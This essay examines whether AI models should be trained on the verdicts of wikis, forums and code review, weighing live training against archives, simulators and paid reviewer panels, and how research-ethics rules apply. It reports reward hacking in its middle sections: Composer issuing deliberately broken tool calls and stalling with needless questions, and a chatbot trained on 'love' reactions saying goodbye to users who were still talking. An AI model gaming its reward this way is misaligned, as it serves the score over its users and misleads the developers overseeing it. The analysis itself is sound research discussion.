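# Should AI Models Be Trained on the Verdicts of Wikis, Forums and Code Review?

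## What it means to train a model on the verdicts of a live community

Here, a public commons is a shared institution that outsiders can join and that volunteers largely run, such as a wiki like Wikipedia, a discussion forum or an open-source software project. When people contribute to it, others decide what happens to their contributions, and each decision is a verdict. Wikipedia editors leave an edit in place or undo it, forum members vote a comment up or down, and the maintainers of an open-source project accept or reject proposed changes to its code. AI developers need very large numbers of judgments on their models' work, and volunteers in the commons produce such judgments all day, in public and for free. A developer could therefore train a model to earn favorable verdicts. People disagree about whether developers should do this, and on what terms.

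### From a code review to a number

The method is reinforcement learning, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines as learning that aims to achieve higher rewards. The reward is a numerical score for what the model did.

A language model might, for example, receive a bug report from an open-source project, read the code, write a fix and submit it as a pull request, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change. A maintainer reads the fix and either merges it into the project or rejects it. The model developer's system then records 1 for a merge or 0 for a rejection.

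Training then uses that number to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to choose each piece of text. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the same bug, and the maintainer reviews them all and merges one. A common training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. In its simplest form, it gives the merged attempt a score of +0.75 and each rejected attempt −0.25, then shifts the weights so that the choices behind the merged attempt become a little more probable and the others a little less. Because the reward doesn't record why the maintainer merged that attempt, training makes whatever set it apart more likely, whether that was correctness, a shorter change or a politer description.

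Most training on human judgment puts more distance between the model and the judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the environment, meaning whatever the model acts on and gets its reward from, as "partly social". Developers can often train a model to fix bugs without human judges, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using the project's automated tests as the main reward wherever they exist. In the pull request above, by contrast, the environment is a working project with people in it. This is a live reward environment, a real setting in which the model acts and whose response becomes its reward.

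### What the verdicts decide

Five kinds of verdict come up most often as possible rewards. Each already has a job.

| Verdict | What it settles | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Whether a change becomes part of the software | The software's users, and the maintainers who must look after the code |
| Edit survival | Whether text stays in a wiki article | The article's readers |
| Upvote | How prominently a comment appears | Readers who start at the top of a thread |
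| "Delta" | Whether a comment changed a member's mind, on the Reddit debating forum r/ChangeMyView | The member who gave it, and others following the argument |
| Helpful rating | Whether a fact-checking note appears under a post on X, in its Community Notes program | Everyone who sees the post |

Nobody designed a community's verdicts to grade a model, and converting them into 1s and 0s loses a good deal of information. Maintainers consider whether a code change works, but also whether anyone needs it and who will maintain it, so a rejection, recorded as a 0, often reflects something other than bad code. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), which examined seven open-source frameworks for training models, found concerns about need or maintenance in 5 of 28 unmerged pull requests and 6 of 88 merged ones, though all five unmerged cases came from a single framework. *Who Finishes the Job?*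 (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests by AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent.

A reward of 1 for a merged pull request is also a noisy signal. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, in which 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. A reward of 1 would credit the model with the reviewer's work. Some merges may also involve no human judgment, since *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another count in which 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review.

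Edit survival is an even stranger verdict, because it mostly means that nobody changed the edit. *HelloFresh* (2024), which tests models on Wikipedia edits, had to invent a rule for it. An edit counts as accepted if its paragraph stays unchanged through at least 2 + L/10 later edits to the article, where L is the article's number of paragraphs, so a 40-paragraph article requires six. The researchers chose this formula by trial and inspection. *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?* (Yardım, Kristof and colleagues, 2018) could predict survival on Wikipedia and in the Linux kernel from who made an edit and which part it touched, without looking at the content. Reviewers may still be judging content, since skilled editors presumably write better edits, but a model trained on edit survival could raise its reward by choosing easier places to contribute.

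### Five degrees of contact

Developers can learn from judgments like these at very different distances from the people who make them.

In archive training, the model learns from records of past verdicts, so it gives the community's volunteers nothing extra to read. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* describes cleaning a large number of accepted pull requests into examples of a problem and its fix. *LLUMI* (2026) built 4,390 preference pairs from upvotes and downvotes in Reddit's mental health communities, on the premise that votes signal how supportive a reply is. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) took citations as the scientific community's feedback. It trained one model to predict which item of a pair was better received, then used that model's comparisons as the reward for training another. The ethical questions are whether the people who wrote the records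 expected this use, whether the license allows it, and whether a post about somebody's depression belongs in a training set.

A model can also learn from real events that it has no power to influence. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that does this with forecasts. At 20:00 each day it issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the following day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it states a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up what happened and computes the reward:

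reward = −(p − z)²

The stated probability is p, and z is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often events occurred. On average, the system discarded about 36% of questions because it could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. A forecast doesn't change the temperature in Dallas, and nobody has to review it, so the main remaining question is about automated collection from websites. A model that could publish its forecasts or bet on them would raise a further concern, because it might earn reward by influencing the event.

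Some AI models are trained on the reactions of a product's own users. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents simply by talking* describes a system that treats a user's repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction and trains on such signals while the agent is in use. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has also trained on its users' reactions. Users of such products chose them and can leave, but they may not know that their reactions train the model, or be able to refuse without giving up the product. The model may also learn to please them at their own expense.

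When a model acts in a commons with permission, the people who respond to it are volunteers who came to do something else. Community permission is the agreement of those who govern a community, while informed consent comes from each person, after they learn what will happen and have a chance to refuse. A moderator can give community permission but can't consent for the members. That leaves open who may speak for a community, what a member who objects can do, and who can call the training off. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) argues that members should be active partners who help shape the model and its use. It notes that r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView have already published research guidelines, which in effect set terms of consent.

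Having a model act in a commons without permission raises all those questions too, and it deceives people if the account hides that it is run by an AI. It also takes volunteers' time without giving them the chance to decline. Researchers have already posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members, although their aim was to measure persuasion rather than to train a model.

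### Deploying, testing and training

Most agents in a commons are deployed to do a job for somebody, not to be trained. The *AIDev* (2026) dataset counts 932,791 pull requests by coding agents across 116,211 repositories on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. A commons can also be used to test how good machine-made work is. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) reports a pilot in which 375 editors saw machine-written descriptions for 3,968 articles over a month and a half. The researchers asked the editors how many of the descriptions they would revert.

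In training, a model's developer uses the community's verdict, such as whether a pull request was merged, to update the model's weights. A maintainer looking at a pull request can't tell whether this is happening, because the code and the review are the same either way. Merges on public projects are also public, so a developer whose agents already open pull requests could start training on the results without changing anything the maintainer sees.

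The volume of attempts does change. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, wrote that learning useful social interactions usually takes hundreds of millions of attempts, and warned that people will abandon an agent long before that. Their own method needed far fewer. Their agent asked strangers on Instagram questions about their photos and learned from the replies. Over 236,000 interactions, the share of questions that drew an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. Han and colleagues' small experiment called for 2,000 forecasts a day. A developer who opened pull requests at that rate would match the whole AIDev count in about fifteen months. Reviewers' verdicts would also take longer to arrive than weather outcomes. The merged pull requests in *From RL Papers to Framework Code* had been open for a median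 of 6.5 days. One large batch of verdicts would not be enough, because developers prefer "on-policy" data, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, comes from the most recent version of the model. Every update therefore requires fresh attempts.

Training also requires an agent to explore. A deployed agent should submit its best work, but an agent in training has to try things that may fail, because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward. In the Instagram study, Krishna and colleagues ran a comparison agent that was free to explore any possible sentence. It drifted into asking users incoherent questions, and they halted it when its response rate fell to 6%. Another agent, rewarded only for getting answers, achieved the highest response rate by retreating to a few easy questions, such as the color of a shirt. Its reward favored this behavior, but the answers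 did not help the image-recognition model they were meant to improve.

The effects of this training are also hard to undo. A maintainer can close a bad pull request and a moderator can delete a comment, but what the model learned from their responses stays in its weights and in every copy, including copies used in communities that had no part in the training. A community that later withdraws its permission can stop further contributions, but the developer would have to retrain the model to remove what it learned from earlier verdicts.

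### What developers have done so far

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an account of rewarding a model when its own live contributions were merged into a codebase, survived on a wiki or earned votes on a forum. Companies disclose little about their training, so this is only weak evidence that nobody does it.

The Instagram experiment is a documented case of live reinforcement learning on strangers, but it ran on a company's platform rather than a volunteer commons, and the reward came from replies rather than votes. Stanford's ethics board approved the study. The team identified a computer science research project at the start of every question and sent each person an explanation 48 hours later, but did not ask for permission beforehand.

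Among commons, Community Notes comes closest to training a model on the verdicts of a live community. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a labeled AI note writer that has a quota and uses a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful. They do not state that ratings of the model's own notes serve as its reward. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, had proposed "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", which computes the reward from predicted ratings. Outside the commons, *RLNVR* (2025) explores social media engagement as a reward and leaves continuous updating on live feedback to future work.

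### Where the positions part

Supporters of learning from real verdicts argue that a model should learn from maintainers' and editors' decisions because they reflect things that tests and paid raters miss. Critics concerned with research ethics reply that volunteers whose reactions train a model are taking part in an experiment, and that this requires their consent. Advocates of community-hosted training would allow such training where the community sets the terms and can limit or stop it.

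Part of the disagreement is empirical. A model rewarded when a community accepts its work may learn to do better work, or it may learn to manipulate people by bypassing or misleading their reasoning. A merge or a helpful rating may stop indicating quality once models are trained to obtain it. Archives and simulated communities might provide most of the benefit without any contact with a live community. The rest of the disagreement is about who can consent to the training on a community's behalf and who does the extra reviewing.

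## The case for live outcomes, and how far archives and replicas can replace them

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for training on real outcomes, though the argument has little to do with wikis or code review. The paper argues that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human-made data that could still improve a strong model, and that a model that only imitates people is unlikely to surpass them. A model that acts and observes the results produces new data, which can become more demanding as the model improves. The paper's leading example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

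### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton object to the usual way of rewarding language models, which they call human prejudgment, where an expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. This limits the model's performance, because it can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A grounded reward measures a consequence of the answer, and it can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only predicts the result from the recipe does not. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals therefore includes likes, visits and sales alongside exam results and energy consumption.

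Some of a commons' verdicts fit this scheme better than others. A delta on r/ChangeMyView resembles the report from the person who ate the cake, because it comes from the member whose mind the comment was meant to change. A merge is closer to prejudgment, because an expert reads the code and decides before any user has run it. A grounded reward for a bug fix would instead depend on whether the bug came back. Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore applies to merges too, since a model can't earn a merge with a better design that the maintainer doesn't appreciate. Unlike a paid rater, the maintainer knows the project and has to live with the code afterwards. That is a good reason to value a merge, but it isn't the reason Silver and Sutton give for grounded rewards.

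In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user states a goal, and a second network combines several signals into a reward that fits it, rather than maximizing one raw signal. The user's later feedback corrects that reward when it goes wrong. They concede that this can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* states the main objection in its title. The proposal is also harder to carry out in a commons. AlphaProof could consult its proof checker a hundred million times without taking up anyone's time, whereas a wiki's verdicts come from its editors. Those editors also have no access to the reward, which the agent's own user corrects in the sketch.

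### A coding model with a new version every five hours

Cursor's training of Composer, its coding model, is a working example of learning from live outcomes. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, the company trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These work well because a computer is fairly easy to copy. The person giving the instructions is much harder to copy, and any model of that person introduces errors that real users would not. So Cursor added a second kind of training, in a repeating cycle:

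1. The current version of Composer works for real users, and software on their machines records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from these sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The company runs the new version through its own tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
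5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. A commons could not match this pace, because Cursor could ship about thirty newer versions in the time a typical merged pull request stays open.

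Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which compare results between users given different versions. In tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%. The first two are modest gains on measures close to the verdicts of a commons. The largest gain is in speed, which a developer can measure without users' judgments. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much the first two gains mattered to users.

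The training also produced two reward hacks, behaviors that raised the reward without serving its purpose. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to issue a broken call on purpose, because a discarded example couldn't bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

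In the second hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward function.

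Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with" because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Their examples give this limited support. Users' annoyance did not correct the model's needless questions before Cursor's monitoring caught them. The broken tool calls went unpenalized because Cursor had discarded the examples in which users might have shown their displeasure. In both cases, the reward failed to reflect the user's experience.

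They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, then raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the reward may not capture what users want. Real users give a developer a second source of evidence about whether the model is improving, if somebody at the company looks at it. They offer much less protection against a hack that pleases them, including the deception that some experiments with approval rewards have produced. In a commons, the needless questions would probably have lasted longer, because each maintainer would have seen a polite contributor asking for details, and only the developer could have seen the same thing happening across thousands of projects.

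### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of a reward that users might well enjoy giving. It is the "love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to earn a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying the weight on predicted hearts. They compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

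| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest gain was from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both trained versions. The paper's introduction says the method maintains helpfulness and safety, which is an overstatement given the 16% drop in safety scores.

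The model gained some of its hearts by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the recorded data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained versions became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and tended to close the conversation. In some exchanges, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye while the user was still talking to it. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

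### Customers and volunteers

The people in both studies had come for the product. A Cursor user wants working code, has accepted the company's terms, and may get a better tool the same day. If the tool gets worse, the user can switch to a competitor and Cursor loses a customer. Meta has a similar stake in keeping its users. Han and colleagues found that when new users gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on their first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. Companies therefore have a reason to fix whatever drives people away, but less reason to fix things that users like and that do them no good. In Meta's case, the version of the chatbot that won the most hearts was also the least helpful.

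A maintainer usually has no contract with the developer whose agent opens a pull request. The project benefits if the patch is good, but the developer owns the improved model and may sell it to people with no connection to the project. A maintainer who leaves gives up something that may have taken years to build, and the developer loses no subscription. Cursor's own business suffers if a training run there goes badly, but when a run goes badly in an open-source project, much of the harm falls on the project.

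Probably the strongest argument a supporter could make to maintainers is that some of them are also customers of coding tools, and a model that had learned their standards might send them better patches. But the projects in the training run would have to do the reviewing before anyone benefited, and the benefit would then go to everyone. The Cursor and Meta studies show that live rewards can change a model in the intended direction. They don't show that a community would have the protections a paying customer has, so it matters how much a developer could learn without going to the community.

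### What archives leave out

Meta's study is also good evidence for training on records. The model that predicted hearts learned entirely from past reactions, and live users only tested the finished chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that live users gave. Even when the chatbot was trained to earn hearts, the model correctly predicted that hearts would go up, but its predictions didn't show how the chatbot would earn them. The records contained plenty of goodbyes at the end of conversations, where people liked them, but presumably very few from a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

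An early attempt to train on a community's votes had to fill a similar gap by hand. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, worked with a very small model, of 125 million parameters, and 6,946 training entries drawn from questions about Python on the programming site Stack Overflow. They turned the votes into rewards in two ways. One divided an answer's votes by the number of answers to the question and rescaled the result. The other used a logarithm, so that each further vote counted for less:

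score = ⌈log₂(1 + votes)⌉

An answer with 7 votes scores 3 and one with 63 votes scores 6. An answer gains another point if the person who asked the question accepted it, and any answer with a negative vote total scores −1. For questions with only one answer, the researchers had their model write a second, which no Stack Overflow member had voted on. Most of these answers were uninformative or wrong, so under the first method the researchers assigned them scores of around −0.5.

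Training with the first reward was stable, and the researchers judged the small model's results comparable to those of a model about twenty times its size without this training. With the second reward, the model fell into repetitive, incoherent text. The two reward models' rankings of answers barely matched, although both had learned from votes on the same site. The researchers had also removed every answer that contained code, because they had no good way to score it, and this excluded much of what programmers vote on. The model was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what a modern one could learn. The mismatch between the two rewards matters more, because any developer who trains on votes has to decide how to turn them into a reward.

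Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested whether a model trained on archived votes can judge behavior that the archive doesn't contain. They used 905,000 posts from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, to train a model to prefer answers with more upvotes. They then had the model and human judges compare pairs of AI-written answers to difficult research questions. The model's choices matched the judges' 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In pairs that set GPT-4 against the weaker ChatGPT, the judges preferred GPT-4 94% of the time, and the model's choices matched theirs 28% of the time.

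The researchers blamed noisy votes, the different style of AI-written answers, and a lack of truly irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. When they added artificial comparisons, such as an on-topic answer against an off-topic one, or an answer with good evidence against one with bad evidence, agreement rose to about 67%. The votes were still part of the mixture, so they weren't worthless. The judges were paid annotators rather than members of Stack Exchange, and some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes. Even so, the earlier score was worse than guessing, which is a reason to doubt that a reward learned from people's posts will carry over to a model's. Training moves a model steadily away from what people have posted, because it favors whatever scores well, whether or not anybody has done it before.

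A developer can get around part of this problem by taking questions from an archive and finding new people to judge the answers. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes such a test, used to measure persuasion and not to train the model. OpenAI collected existing posts from r/ChangeMyView, had its models write replies, and asked human evaluators to rate these and real members' persuasive replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, it estimated that a reply from o3-mini or either of two other OpenAI models had roughly an 80–90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. Nobody on the forum had to read a machine's argument, but the evaluators were judging persuasiveness as outsiders, so the test couldn't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

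The forum's moderators accepted that trade. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects," and said they were happy to give data to researchers, especially those who ask first.

### Copying the project, or the people

A model can act in a replica, which it can't do in an archive. For software, the developer copies a project as it stood before some past change, asks the model to make that change, and runs automated tests on the result. The model can try something that nobody has tried and get test results within minutes, as often as the developer likes.

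The tests capture only part of what the original contributors knew. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built this way from the histories of real projects, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI attributes these problems to the source material. People wrote the bug reports and patches for one another, often over long discussions, and a test written to confirm one patch can wrongly grade a different one. Used as rewards, overly strict tests would teach a model to guess at hidden details, and overly loose ones would teach it to stop early.

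Even good tests leave out most of what a maintainer cares about. Researchers can try to capture the rest by having another language model play the user or the reviewer. They have studied simulated customers far more than simulated reviewers, and have mostly found the simulated customers too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. The simulators made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several findings that ordinary chat models make predictable, cooperative users. These findings have led some researchers to train simulators on human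 data instead.

The choice of simulator matters too. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Among the participants they recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulated users were the worst stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer who trained on these simulators would risk producing an agent that works less well for those speakers.

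Training with simulated users can still teach a model skills that carry over to real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, which trained agents on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. A mid-sized open model outperformed commercial ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result. Those tasks reward an agent for working out what a cooperative person wants, but a maintainer is often most useful when rejecting a change. If a simulated maintainer approves every attempt to fix a bug, the model has no differences in reward to learn from.

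### Paying the reviewers

A developer can also hire the people whose judgment it wants. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows what their reviews can add to automated tests. Four active maintainers from three well-known Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents in private copies of the projects. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

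The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some failed to fix the bug. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt at each patch, and could not respond to comments, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The gap does show that a reward based on tests alone can credit many patches that maintainers would reject.

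The 68% also matters to the case for live outcomes. Merging may depend partly on who reviews the patch, in which case live merges would be a noisy reward too. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their rejections were close calls. Or the panel may have lacked something the original reviewers had, since it couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and the bugs were old. We can't tell from METR's study which explanation is right, and a developer would want to know before concluding that live maintainers give better verdicts than paid ones.

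The great advantage of a paid panel over an archive or a simulator is that its experts see what the model has just done, so they can react to behavior that no record contains. A maintainer who sees the same needless question on ten patches in a row can say so. Panelists have also agreed to do the work, and they can stop. But they don't have to maintain the code, nobody's software breaks if they are wrong, and they have little reason to ask whether a change is worth having when the bug was fixed years ago. They are also expensive. A developer who couldn't afford to have them judge every attempt would train a reward model on a sample of their decisions. The developer would then face Meta's problem with the goodbyes, though the experts could label the new behavior when it appeared.

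### A small live check

The last option is to train on substitutes and use the real setting only to check the result. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) propose this for office software in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*. They built synthetic copies of parts of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's tools for tracking tasks and sharing documents, and rewarded small models for making the right calls in the right order. The average reward for creating a Confluence page rose from 0.35 to 1.00. But each of their five scenarios had only 6 to 12 prompts, and they did not test the trained models on new prompts. One reward was so loose that an untrained model received the full reward in a run that changed the same kind of setting nine times. They plan to do the live check with a small amount of work in a real but isolated account, but have not yet done so.

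Their copies also contained no people. Meta's study comes closest to carrying out the idea with human reactions, since it trained on recorded hearts and ended with a live comparison. That comparison took at least a million prompts per version, largely because hearts are so rare. Merges are much more common. By a standard statistical calculation, telling a 50% merge rate from a 60% one takes a little under 400 pull requests for each version of a model, or about 800 to compare two. The *FutureWorld* forecasting system makes more than twice that many attempts in a day. Some problems, such as a model that won't stop asking questions, would show up after fewer pull requests.

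Eight hundred pull requests would still burden maintainers, and a developer would need permission to send them. But a check imposes less on them than training does. The model can submit its best work instead of exploring, the developer can say what it is doing, and it doesn't have to train on the maintainers' answers. If the check reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can show examples to a paid panel and train on the panel's judgments.

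This arrangement would be slower than Cursor's cycle, and it could fall behind a community whose standards are changing. METR expects that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more code, and a panel working through old bugs would miss that change. No published study appears to have trained the same model once on a community's live verdicts and once on substitutes like these, so it is unknown how much of an advantage live training would keep.

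## What research ethics asks before people are experimented on online

Even a live check of 800 pull requests would use volunteers' time to answer a developer's question. Medicine and psychology have had rules for decades about using people in research, and the rules US researchers follow are based on *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979. The commission had in mind far worse abuses than unwanted patches, such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease.

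### The main texts

The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, so in most cases they must enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Under this principle, the commission told reviewers to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach, and against burdening groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on social experimentation and left that to a later body.

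The Common Rule turned these principles into regulation across the US government in 1991, and federal agencies revised it substantially in 2017. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics board of at least five people. One member must come from outside the institution and one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, but no member has to belong to the group under study.

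Researchers must also obtain informed consent unless the board waives it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a board can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. Where appropriate, researchers who get a waiver must give the subjects relevant information afterwards.

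Security researchers often experiment on computer systems in ways that could harm the people who rely on them. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the Belmont principles to such work. Its main change is to focus on whether a study could harm humans, instead of whether it has human subjects. It also adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should be open about their methods and accountable for what they do. The guidance is meant for both corporate and academic researchers but has no means of enforcement.

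The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, mostly offers questions for researchers to work through, such as what people in a particular venue expect. Version 3.0 of its guidelines (AoIR, 2019) supplements those of 2002 and 2012 and covers big data and AI, among other topics. AoIR accepts that researchers can't ask everyone in a very large dataset for consent, and suggests asking individuals before quoting them. That is sensible for archives, but it doesn't help someone who has to read and answer an agent's post. Version 3.0 predates agents built on language models, and AoIR's *Ethics* page lists nothing newer.

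### Is a maintainer who answers a patch a human subject?

Suppose a training run submits patches to open-source projects and comments to r/ChangeMyView, then learns from which patches are merged and which comments earn deltas. Whether the Common Rule applies depends first on who conducts and funds the run, because the rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university lab with a federal grant for the work falls under it, but an AI company spending its own money generally does not. State law can reach further, as in Maryland, which applies the federal standards to research on people there regardless of who funds it.

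The rule also applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A lab testing whether merges make a better reward than automated tests is doing research, but a company that just wants a better coding model can say it is developing a product, even if both send a maintainer the same pull request. The model's new skills may well generalize, but they are stored in its weights, and the Belmont commission's examples of generalizable knowledge were theories, principles and statements of relationships.

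The commission contrasted research with practice, which it defined as work, such as medical treatment, that is designed solely to benefit the patient or client and has a reasonable chance of success. Training a model on a maintainer's verdicts isn't practice in this sense either. The maintainer has neither the protections of a research subject nor a professional obliged to act in their interest. The commission also held that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. By that standard, a company that trains a product and publishes a study of the method should have the whole activity reviewed.

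If the run is research, the next issue is whether the maintainer is a human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyzes it. Interaction includes communication, and a maintainer who answers a patch is communicating with the developer's agent. Using software to send the message shouldn't matter, since researchers already send surveys that way. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, and adding a comment to a debate fits that description fairly well.

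The phrase "about whom" is hard to apply. A delta is clearly information about a person, because it records that somebody's mind changed. A lab could argue that a merge is only information about a patch, and a university ethics board decided that a study sending deliberately flawed patches to Linux was not research on human subjects. The argument is weaker for a training run, because over thousands of verdicts the model learns what makes reviewers approve a patch, which is information about the reviewers.

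The exemptions don't help much either. The rule exempts some surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior, but submitting a patch goes beyond observing. It also exempts brief, harmless interventions, though only with adults who agree beforehand. If the researchers mislead people about the nature or purpose of the study, those people must have agreed to be misled. An unannounced agent on a forum doesn't meet these conditions, and its developer usually can't tell which members are adults.

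A board might still waive consent for the patches, because reviewing bad patches is part of a maintainer's daily life and the risk therefore looks minimal. Risk is defined in terms of harm or discomfort, and an extra hour of unpaid work hardly counts as either. The board also wouldn't consider how the model was used afterwards, because under the Common Rule boards should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If a developer trained a model to persuade people on one forum and then sold it to political campaigns, the board wouldn't review the campaigns' use of it.

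| Training run | Does the Common Rule require consent or a waiver? | Moral reason to ask people first |
|---|---|---|
| A federally funded lab trains on downloaded public threads | Usually not | Weak for routine code reviews, stronger for posts about someone's health |
| The same lab posts comments and learns from deltas | Yes | Strong, since the aim is to change people's minds |
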